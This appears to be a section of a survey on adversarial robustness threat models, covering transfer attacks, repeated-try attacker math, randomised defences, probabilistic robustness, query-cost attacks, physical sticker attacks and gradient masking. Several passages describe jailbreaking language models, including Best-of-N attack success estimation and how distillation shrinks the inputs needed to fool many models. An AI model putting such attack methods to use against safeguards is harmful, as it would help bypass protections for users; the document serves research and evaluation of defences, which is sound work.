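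Different models can also make the same mistakes. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow illustrates why with two simple classifiers that distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. They were trained on different images but learned similar parameters, so an input that fools one is likely to fool the other. Adversarial examples often transfer even between quite different kinds of learning algorithm. When two models make the same number of errors, he recommends the one whose errors are less likely to be shared with related models.

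Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure this risk for a group of models by counting how many different attack inputs are needed for each model to fail on at least one. For a group of eight models, the count ranges from one, if a single input fools them all, to eight, if each model needs its own. When few inputs are enough, they say the group has a "vulnerability monoculture", by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy.

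Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so the paper estimates it with a step-by-step search. Each step looks for an input that fools as many of the remaining models as possible, then sets those models aside. The estimate can be too high because the search may miss an input that fools more models at once.

They used this method to study distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, the "teacher". They took two groups of language models and trained every model in them on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model counted as fooled if it complied with a harmful request. The average number of inputs needed to fool the whole group fell each time:

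| Group | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After also training on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

By the end, an attacker needed fewer than two inputs on average to fool all six models in the smaller group.

Part of the decline could come from the models becoming individually weaker, since further training can erode a model's safeguards whoever the teacher is. However, this does not seem to explain all of it. In a separate group of ten small language models, training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs reduced average individual robustness by 5.3% but reduced the number of inputs needed to fool 85% of the group by 15.0%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found a clearer difference between individual and group robustness in 20 classifiers of handwritten digits.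 After training on labels from a shared teacher, the classifiers were about as hard to fool individually as before, but an attacker needed noticeably fewer inputs to fool most of them.

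## Does the attacker need one success or reliable success?

Some attackers need to succeed only once and can fail as often as they like, such as someone who uploads fake images until a detector approves one. Others must succeed every time. A person travelling under someone else's name may get only one chance at each border checkpoint with face recognition, and may have to pass several on the same trip.

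Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad P(\text{success every time}) = p^k$$

With one try, both probabilities equal $p$, but they diverge as the number of tries grows. If $p$ is 10%, an attacker with ten tries has a 65% chance of at least one success and a 1 in 10 billion chance of ten successes. If $p$ is 90%, at least one success is almost certain, but the chance of ten successes is only 35%.

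Rearranging the first formula gives the number of tries needed to reach a target chance of success $\tau$:

$$k = \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 1%, the first success takes 100 tries on average, but an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success has to plan for 299.

These formulas require something to change between tries: either the attacker varies the input, or the model's answers vary.

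### When the chance of success differs between inputs

Some inputs are easier to attack than others. A tester who measures only the average chance of success, $\bar p$, and puts it into the formulas will get both answers wrong. For two tries, the errors depend only on the variance of $p$ across inputs:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-\bar p)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(p) \qquad\qquad P(\text{two successes}) = \bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

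The average therefore overstates the chance of at least one success and understates the chance of succeeding every time. This holds for any larger number of tries too, because $(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$ are both convex functions of $p$, and the average of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average.

The table compares three cases in which the average chance is 10%. The attacker receives one random input and uses it for all ten tries.

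| Chance of success per try | At least one success in ten tries | Ten successes in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every input | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% for half of the inputs, 19% for the other half | 49% | 1 in 33 million |
| 100% for one input in ten, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% |

In the last case, extra tries don't help the attacker, because an input that fails on the first try will fail every time.

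This changes if the attacker can switch inputs. An attacker who draws a new random input for each try has a 65% chance of at least one success in all three cases, so the formula with the average is exact for this attacker. A tester therefore needs to know whether the attacker has one particular goal, such as getting a specific person through a checkpoint, or would accept success on any of many inputs.

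### When is another try worth the cost?

Suppose a success is worth $G$ to the attacker and each failure costs them $C$. One try has an expected value of $pG - (1-p)C$, so it is worth making if

$$\frac{G}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The right-hand side is also the average number of failures before the first success, so an attacker who can keep trying until they succeed has the same break-even point as one who gets a single try. More tries increase the profit from a worthwhile attack, but they cannot make an unprofitable attack worthwhile if $p$ and the costs stay the same.

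At a robust accuracy of 95%, Goodfellow's intruder with patterned glasses has at most a 5% chance of success, so an attempt is worthwhile only if the gain from getting in is more than 19 times the loss from being caught. At a robust accuracy of 99.9%, the gain must be more than 999 times the loss. For someone uploading fakes from anonymous accounts, the loss $C$ is close to zero, so almost any chance of success is enough. If each attempt also has a fixed cost $c$, such as a fee per query, it is worthwhile when $pG > c + (1-p)C$.

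An attacker who must succeed $k$ times in a row can use the same rule with $p^k$ in place of $p$. Suppose a traveller has to pass three checkpoints and loses the same amount wherever they are caught. With a 90% chance of passing each checkpoint, they pass all three 73% of the time, and the trip is worthwhile if the reward exceeds about 0.37 times the loss. With a 50% chance at each, the reward must exceed seven times the loss.

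Attackers often don't know $p$ for their input, and each failure is evidence that it is low. In the second case in the table, $p$ is either 1% or 19%. Before the first try, the attacker estimates a 10% chance of success, so trying is worthwhile only if a success gains more than 9 times what a failure loses. After ten failures, $p$ is probably 1%, the estimated chance of success has fallen to about 3%, and a success has to gain about 31 times what a failure loses. A defender can therefore discourage some persistent attackers without stopping every attack, provided that attackers lose something when they fail.

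### Can randomness protect a classifier?

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow argued that if two models make errors on the same volume of inputs, the safer one is a stochastic model that does not keep making the same mistake on the same input.

In his article a year later, Goodfellow showed that this protection is limited if the model's probabilities are fixed. Suppose an attacker finds a picture of a dog for which the model's most likely answer is "cat". The probabilities of "dog" and "cat" cannot add up to more than 100%, and "dog" is the less likely of the two, so the model answers "dog" less than half the time. An attacker who keeps sending this picture will cause an error on more than half of their queries. If "dog" and "cat" tie as the most likely answers, the error rate can be exactly half.

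The limit is lower for an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer. With ten classes, the most likely answer may have a probability just above 10%, so an attacker who wants that answer may succeed only about one time in ten.

Randomness also makes the attacker's search harder, because they have to send each promising input several times to estimate its error rate. They then have to decide whether to keep using the best input so far or look for a better one.

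Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They consider an attacker who sends the same input repeatedly and needs only one error. They call the attacker's advantage the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

Suppose a stochastic classifier labels an image correctly 99% of the time. The chance that it does so 100 times in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the developer instead draws the random numbers once and reuses them for every query, there is a 99% chance that the classifier is right all 100 times. Averaged over possible draws, this deterministic version is safer against an attacker who needs only one error. It is not safer for every image, because an unlucky draw produces an error every time.

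### The randomised smoothing test

Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. They made the defence deterministic by resetting the random number generator before each prediction, so that every prediction used the same set of noise samples.

Researchers classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and shuffled the answers into groups, each representing one prediction by majority vote. The share of groups with the wrong majority gave the chance of an error on that image, from which they could calculate how often an attacker would succeed within a given number of tries. This attacker only had to resubmit the unaltered image.

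The randomised version became less accurate as the attacker made more tries, while the deterministic version's accuracy stayed the same. The randomised version did worse for every group size tested, including the 100 copies that the defence's original developers used.

Voting over larger groups of noisy copies reduces the problem because the result varies less, but it does not remove it. Suppose there are only two labels and the model classifies 60% of noisy copies of an image correctly. A vote of 101 copies will be wrong about 2% of the time, so an attacker who sends the image 100 times has a more than 80% chance of seeing at least one error.

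### Does randomness stop a white-box search?

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps defend against a white-box attacker who searches for a small, damaging change. For randomised smoothing, the versions with and without randomness were about equally robust once each vote used at least five noisy copies of the input. For a second defence, which adds noise and then cleans the image with an energy-based model, the two versions were nearly identical in robustness.

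DiffPure, the third defence, showed a larger difference. It adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. The aim is to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Robust accuracy depended on how many noise patterns the defence used:

| Noise patterns | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, used every time | 67% |
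| Two, used in turn | 83% |
| New random noise each time (the original defence) | 88% |

Using three patterns in turn gave the same result as the original. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from cleaning the image, since the version with one pattern keeps about three quarters of that robustness.

The remaining 21 percentage points may partly reflect a weakness in the attack. The defence uses two patterns in a fixed order, so nothing is random once it is running. An attacker who knew both patterns could design an image to defeat one of them and send it twice, and the defence would use the vulnerable pattern on one of the two tries. Robust accuracy against that attacker would be about 67% at most, rather than 83%.

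Randomness "hinders evaluators" by disrupting the attacks they run, so a weak defence can receive a high score. Lucas and colleagues give the example of an earlier defence that applied random transformations to each image. It resisted the best attacks of its time until other researchers included the same transformations in their attack. A deterministic defence is easier to check because a tester can search a small region around an image by brute force, and any error found there will happen again.

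### Why both claims can be right

Goodfellow considers an attacker who has found an input that works and wants to use it many times, while Lucas and colleagues consider one who has a particular input and needs a single error. Two hypothetical classifiers, each with an average error rate of 10%, illustrate the difference. The deterministic one always errs on the same 10% of images and never on the others, while the stochastic one errs 10% of the time on every image.

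| Attacker | Deterministic classifier | Stochastic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Has one random image and needs one error in ten tries | 10% chance | 65% chance |
| Uses a new random image for each of ten tries and needs one error | 65% chance | 65% chance |
| Chooses the best image in advance and must succeed ten times in a row | 100% chance | 1 in 10 billion chance |
| Chooses the best image in advance and sends it 1,000 times | 1,000 errors | About 100 errors |

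Randomness helps the first attacker, makes no difference to the second, and greatly weakens the other two. Real stochastic classifiers usually offer less protection than this invented one, because their most likely answer is wrong for some inputs. An attacker who finds an image with an error rate of 60% has about a 22% chance of passing three checkpoints in a row. That would still deter many travellers, but an attacker who needs only one success in three tries would have a 94% chance.

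A stochastic classifier's robust accuracy means little unless the tester also reports how many times the attacker could submit each image.

### Probabilistic robustness

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring the probability that a random change to an input makes a model fail. They argued that checking only whether a damaging change exists doesn't show how common such changes are. Some risk is acceptable in most applications, so the developer of a self-driving car might want to show that the chance of an error is below a set limit.

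This probability can be too small to measure by simple random sampling. Webb and colleagues start with a set of random changes, keep the tenth that bring the model closest to an error, make slightly varied copies of those, and repeat. Each round reaches changes about ten times rarer, so nine rounds can reach changes with a probability of one in a billion. They tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 172 test cases that each contained at least one error. Ten billion random samples missed the errors in eight of them, while the step-by-step method found errors in all 172.

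Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turned the idea into a pass mark for each input. They count an input as safe if the share of random changes that cause an error is no more than a tolerance $\rho$:

$$P_{\delta}\big[\text{the model errs on } x+\delta\big] \le \rho$$

If $\rho$ is 1%, the model has to be right for at least 99% of the changes. The results can differ greatly from robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, Robey and colleagues compared three networks:

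| Training method | Unaltered images | Safe against 99% of random changes | Robust accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method performs best against random changes and loses little accuracy on unaltered images, but an attacker who searches for a damaging change succeeds more than 99% of the time.

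This gap can occur because a random change to an image with thousands of pixel values rarely points in a harmful direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat near the image. Only 1% of random changes with an $L_2$ size of up to epsilon would move the image towards the boundary by more than about 4% of epsilon. An image 5% of epsilon from the boundary would therefore pass at $\rho = 1\%$, although an attacker who knew the right direction could cross the boundary using a twentieth of the permitted change.

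Robey and colleagues proved a related result for an idealised task with two bell-shaped clusters of data. As the number of dimensions grows, the extra error from requiring robustness to 99% of changes, or any other fixed share below 100%, shrinks towards zero, but the extra error from requiring robustness to every change does not.

### Which attacker does it leave out?

Probabilistic robustness leaves out any attacker who can search for damaging changes. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable when there is "an explicit and effective adversary", because the damaging changes may be so rare that random sampling has no chance of finding them. Others who favour such measures are also concerned with accidents. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) bases its definition on the observation that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions.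 *Statistically robust neural network classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2021) gives the example of changes that arise by chance rather than from an attacker.

The measure can also fail against an attacker who tries many random changes without searching. If 1% of changes to an image cause an error, the image passes at a tolerance of $\rho = 1\%$. But an attacker who tries 100 random changes has a 63% chance of causing at least one error, and one who tries 299 has a 95% chance. To keep the chance below 5% for an attacker with 1,000 tries, the tolerance would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

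Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale between random and worst-case changes. Their measure is the ordinary average loss over random changes at $q=1$, and it gives more weight to large losses as $q$ grows, approaching the largest loss. Robey and colleagues object that $q$ has no clear practical meaning, whereas a developer can interpret $\rho$ as the share of changes that may cause an error.

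Training for one kind of robustness can reduce the other. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, modified adversarial training so that the most damaging examples count for less. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with their method had 80.62% accuracy on the largest random changes they tested, compared with 77.03% for standard PGD training. Its accuracy against a PGD attack was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for standard training. This loss of worst-case robustness, about 13 percentage points, is much larger than the gain, though they call it "nominal".

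Ordinary adversarial training may be a better choice for a developer who does not know which kind of change to expect. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained by 13 methods. In most cases, adversarial training improved robustness to both adversarial and random changes more than methods designed for random changes did. Those methods did better on unaltered images, and their results on training data better predicted their results on new data.

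### Predicting success after many tries

A tester could measure how often an attacker succeeds within 1,000 tries by making 1,000 tries for every goal, but this takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER, a method that predicts the result from far fewer tries. The paper applies it to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with a request it should refuse.

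The two simplest predictions err in opposite directions. Using the average chance of success for every request gives a prediction that is too high, for the reason given earlier. Estimating a separate chance for each request tends to give one that is too low. If a request fails 100 times out of 100, the tester estimates its chance as zero and predicts that it will never succeed, even though its true chance might be 1 in 500.

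SABER assumes that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a chance close to zero. The tester counts the successes for each request and finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make these counts most likely. For large $k$, the attack success rate within $k$ attempts is then approximately

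$$\mathrm{ASR}_k \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. If every request had the same chance of success, the share of requests that never succeed would shrink exponentially as $k$ grows. Here it shrinks much more slowly, as a power of $k$, because the requests that remain are mostly the difficult ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, the attacker needs four times as many tries to halve that share.

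The version of SABER that usually worked best starts from the success rate measured after $n$ tries and uses $\alpha$ to extend it:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose an attacker succeeds on 70% of requests within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The predicted rate for 1,000 tries is about 88%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two automated judges that decided whether each answer was harmful. Using 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the share of requests on which an attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average error was 12.04 points when they estimated a separate chance of success for each request. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.54% and the true rate was 88.59%.

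They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalisation was less successful on the first try than one that adds specially generated text to the request, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A tester who compared the two on one try each would pick the wrong one to represent a persistent attacker.

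### How many tries does a target rate require?

The same formula can be solved for the number of tries needed to reach a target success rate $\tau$:

$$k_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR}_n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In the example with a 70% success rate after 100 tries, reaching 95% takes about 8,800 tries. If every request had the same chance of success, it would take only about 250. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more tries the attacker needs. (One passage in the SABER paper has this backwards, but the formula is clear.)

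Feng, Liu and colleagues checked three of these predictions for a target of 95%, using 200 tries per request:

| Attack and target model | Predicted tries | Actual tries |
|---|---|---|
| Random text changes, Llama-3.1-8B | 466 | 484 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 382 | 320 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 197 | 223 |

Predictions for much larger numbers of tries are riskier. A beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If a model would never comply with certain requests, the true rate would level off below 100%. The method also treats tries as independent, so it may underestimate an attacker who learns from each failure. The fitted values apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge used to produce them.

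The judge's errors matter more as the attacker makes more tries. If a judge mistakenly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries against a model that always refuses still has a 63% chance of at least one recorded "success".

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter rule that counts a jailbreak only if all $k$ evaluations label it harmful. When they raised $k$ from 1 to 10, measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. One attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%. If every prompt had had the same 96% chance of a harmful verdict, the rate would have fallen to 66%, so assuming that every prompt has the average rate again understates how often an attack succeeds every time. The evaluation set had only ten prompts.

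Monteuuis and colleagues attribute the fall entirely to the judge, because it disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. The fall therefore does not show that the jailbreaks themselves were unreliable. To find out whether an attacker can rely on a jailbreak, a tester would have to send the prompt to the target model repeatedly and judge each new answer.

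## Where does the standard definition assume too strong an attacker?

The maximum in the expected worst-case risk assumes an attacker who knows the model completely, has unlimited computing power, sees each input before choosing how to change it, and controls exactly what the model receives. A security-style attacker may have none of these powers, but can choose which input to start from and reuse an altered input that worked.

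Each threat model allows attacks that the other does not. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of unaltered images and makes no further errors under any permitted change. Its robust accuracy is 98%, yet a test set attack would soon find one of its errors. Suppose a second classifier makes no errors on unaltered images, but every image has one permitted change that causes an error and takes $2^{100}$ attempts to find. Its robust accuracy is zero under the standard definition, although no real attacker would fool it.

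### How much does knowledge of the model help?

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, argue that the labels "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse. They sort an attacker's knowledge into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and any added defence. Within a category, one piece of information ranks above another if an attacker can easily work out the second from the first. A model's parameters rank above its scores for each label, because anyone with the parameters can compute the scores. The scores rank above the final label, which is the label with the highest score. Other pieces, such as the training data and the ability to query the model, have no ranking because each gives an attacker information that the other doesn't.

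They gathered 83 recent papers on attacking image classifiers and compared the results of the most relevant ones. Against undefended models, the attacks produced these error rates:

| What the attacker has | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Over 95% | 99.96% |
| The model's scores | 98.5% | 100% |
| Only the model's labels | 99.49% | No result |
| No access, but the training data and method | 72% to 93%, with one attack at 19% | 92.62% |
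| No access, the training method and unrelated data | No result | 47.19% |

The comparison is rough, because the papers used different models and different limits on how much an input could be changed, and the rates include errors the models would have made anyway. Still, hiding an undefended model's parameters gives it almost no protection from an attacker who can query it, and not much from one who can train a good substitute.

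Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought. The evidence is weaker for well-defended models. One transfer attack caused error rates of 41% to 52% on four CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples made for other models. On a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, it raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. White-box attacks on a different set of robust networks caused error rates of about 42% on average. Secrecy may therefore help a robust model more than an undefended one.

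### Can limited computing power protect a classifier?

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that a classifier can withstand every attacker with realistic computing power even though there are small changes to an input that would fool it. The paper defines security with a game similar to the one for signature forgery, except that the attacker receives a randomly drawn input. The attacker wins by changing that input, within a set limit, so that the classifier mislabels it instead of rejecting it.

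Their construction adds digital signatures to an ordinary classification task:

1. Take any classifier that usually works but is easy to fool.
2. For each input, generate a new pair of keys and sign the input. Attach the signature and the verification key, but not the signing key.
3. Store the verification key in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key even if many of its bits change.
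4. Have the new classifier check the signature. If it is valid, return the original classifier's answer, and otherwise reject the input.

An attacker who alters the image has to forge a signature for the new version. They can't avoid this by substituting their own key and signing the altered image with it, because the error-correcting code forces them to change more bits than the limit allows. Changing only the signature achieves nothing, because the image is still the same.

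As in the forgery game, an attacker with unlimited computing power can try every signature. Suppose the original classifier errs on 2% of inputs, and on 60% if an attacker can flip 100 bits. If signatures are 300 bits long, 400 flips are enough to alter the image and replace the signature. The new classifier's expected worst-case risk with 400 flips is therefore at least 60%, but an attacker with realistic computing power can hardly raise the error rate above 2%.

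This has not led to a practical defence, mainly because every input comes with its own keys. An attacker who can submit their own image can generate a pair of keys, sign the image and pass the check. The guarantee depends on someone other than the attacker supplying the original input, so it does not protect against a spammer or a phone thief. A test set attack can also still find the 2% of ordinary errors.

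Real objects don't come with signatures either. A trusted camera could sign its photographs, which would reveal later tampering with the files, but an attacker could still put a sticker on a stop sign before the camera takes the picture. Garg and colleagues also built a task in which the classifier must always answer, but that version can no longer be added to any existing task. They left open whether computational limits can help with natural problems such as image recognition.

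For some kinds of data, limiting the attacker's computing power doesn't help. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, shows that when the parts of an input are statistically independent, as in a string of random bits, an efficient attacker can find damaging changes that affect only a small share of the input.

Computing the exact worst change to an image is NP-hard, but that describes the hardest cases, and ordinary attacks often come close to the exact answer. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran seven attacks on small image networks and kept the best result for each input. On average, these best results overestimated the size of the smallest damaging change by only 2% to 5%. So, at least for small networks, an attacker with unlimited computing power is not much stronger than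 a real one.

Marro and Lombardi also proved that, if a widely believed conjecture holds, the defender's problem is strictly harder than the attacker's in the worst case, even for a single input. The attacker needs to find one change that causes an error, while the defender needs to find parameters for which no change does.

### When one side has more computing power

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, dropped the assigned starting point and let a computationally limited attacker submit anything. The defender can flag suspicious inputs. They proved that every classification task that a learner can master within a certain amount of computation has at least one of the following:

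- an attack that fools every defender with much less computing power, using inputs that such defenders cannot tell apart from ordinary ones
- a defence against every attacker with much less computing power, which either answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flags them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs

"Much less" means roughly the square root. Ignoring constants, a party that can perform a trillion steps can beat any opponent limited to fewer than a million.

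The theorem does not show which of the two exists for a task such as recognising photographs, and its guarantees can be very weak. For one choice of constants, the defence either keeps its error rate on the attacker's inputs to 25% or flags those inputs at a rate that differs from normal by 0.005 percentage points.

Gluch and colleagues also studied tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a task of this kind in which a defender can withstand certain attackers by doing extra computation after seeing the input. Those attackers would defeat any fixed model trained with the same resources. The task is artificial, but it shows that the timing of the defender's computation can matter, as well as the amount.

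### What does a query cost?

The standard definition has no query limit because a white-box attacker can test changes on their own copy of the model, but a black-box attacker has to send each change to the real system. Researchers usually measure the difficulty of a black-box attack by the total number of queries, which makes sense if every query is equally difficult to make.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that this is unrealistic for a filter. A social media site may accept a thousand holiday photographs without complaint but suspend an account after a few images that its filter labels as pornographic. They therefore add a separate price for flagged queries, the ones the filter labels as bad:

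$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number flagged, $c_0$ is the basic price of a query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the additional price of a flagged one.

They ran existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier, counting a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the label that the attacker wanted to avoid. At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. The last two columns below use invented prices of 0.1 cents per query and an extra $1 per flagged query:

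| Attack | Queries | Flagged | Cost at a flat price | Cost with the extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | $9.73 | $4,985 |
| Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 | $4.56 | $3,848 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | $1.75 | $955 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | $0.33 | $244 |

(The figures for RayS are for changes limited in the $L_\infty$ norm, and the others are for the $L_2$ norm.)

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries that the filter accepts. Many attacks mix a forbidden image with an acceptable one in different proportions to find the point where the filter's answer changes. Suppose there are 1,000 possible mixtures. Repeatedly halving the range takes about 10 queries, of which about half are flagged. Starting from the acceptable image and moving toward the forbidden one a step at a time could take hundreds of queries, but only the last one is flagged.

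With methods based on this idea, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of RayS cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 while making 2.1 to 3.4 times more harmless ones. It also worked against a commercial filter. Their version of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8 but made at least 350 times more harmless ones. That would be worthwhile only if avoiding one flagged query were worth making roughly a thousand harmless ones.

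*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these methods can send millions of harmless queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also a burden on the attacker, and proposes attacks that account for both kinds of query. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries would be more than enough to alert a defender.

Query prices are therefore a real obstacle for an attacker who has to learn from the target system, but a much smaller one for someone who prepares the input on a substitute model and submits it once.

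### What if the attacker can't see the whole input?

The standard attacker sees the complete input before changing any part of it. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who plays a quiet noise to make a speech recogniser mishear a person who is talking. The longer this attacker listens to a word, the more they know about it, but the less of it they can still change. Preparing a change also takes time, and one attack method available then needed about an hour for a single recording.

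A universal perturbation avoids the problem because the attacker prepares it in advance, but it cannot adapt to the speaker. Gong and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate an ordinary attack that sees the whole recording. At each moment, their network uses the sound so far to choose the noise to add next. *ROOM* (2022) also does part of the work in advance, then finishes the attack when the input arrives. It outperformed existing attacks that had the same time after the input arrived.

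An attacker may also have to choose which inputs to attack as they arrive. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and Berard, 2021) compares this to hiring the best few candidates from a series of interviews when each decision is immediate and final. In its experiments, a simple one-step attack with a good rule for choosing inputs could outperform stronger attacks, so even a limited choice of inputs can make up for a weaker method of changing them.

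### What if the attacker can't control every pixel?

Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often assume, without stating it, that the attacker can set the model's input values directly. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot do this, because the camera's angle, the light and the sensor all affect the final image. Let $t$ stand for these random effects. The attacker has to choose one change before knowing what $t$ will be, so

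$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(\theta,t(x+\delta),y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta,t(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The left side is the average loss that the sticker can cause, and the right side is the loss an attacker could cause by adjusting the sticker for every photograph. The Expectation over Transformation attack corresponds to the left side, because it simulates many values of $t$ and searches for a change that works well on average.

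*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that digital adversarial examples become less effective when someone prints or photographs them, and that those that work on real objects often have obvious or strange patterns. So a physical attacker has less precision than the standard definition assumes, but may be free to make much larger changes.

Even an attack that fools the model may not affect the product built around it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks designed to hide stop and speed limit signs on four commercial car models. The attackers had no access to the cars' software and prepared their stickers on other sign-recognition models. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with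 an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If an attack had a 90% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, it would work at all of them only 12% of the time. Real video frames are not independent, so this is only an illustration. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough.

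These results do not show that commercial cars are secure. The stickers worked every time in two of the combinations, even though nobody had designed the attacks for these systems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also cites mixed evidence from earlier studies. In one, attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time could still leave the complete driving system unaffected. In another, patches on the road steered cars out of their lane before a driver could have reacted.

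### Why researchers still assume a strong attacker

The best argument for assuming a strong attacker is the record of defences whose developers assumed a weaker one. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that three papers had shown to be less robust than originally reported.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference, all meant to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, which hid errors from attackers without removing them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's developers had set. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy.

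They found three ways in which a defence can hide its gradients, and a way around each one:

| How the defence hides gradients | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|
| It includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values | Run the step normally, but compute the gradient as if a similar, smooth step had replaced it |
| It changes the input or the network at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
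| It processes the input through so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes | Describe the input with different variables, so the attacker can skip those steps |

A defence might round every pixel value to one of ten levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But rounding leaves the picture almost the same, so the attacker can compute gradients without the rounding step and still find changes that fool the model.

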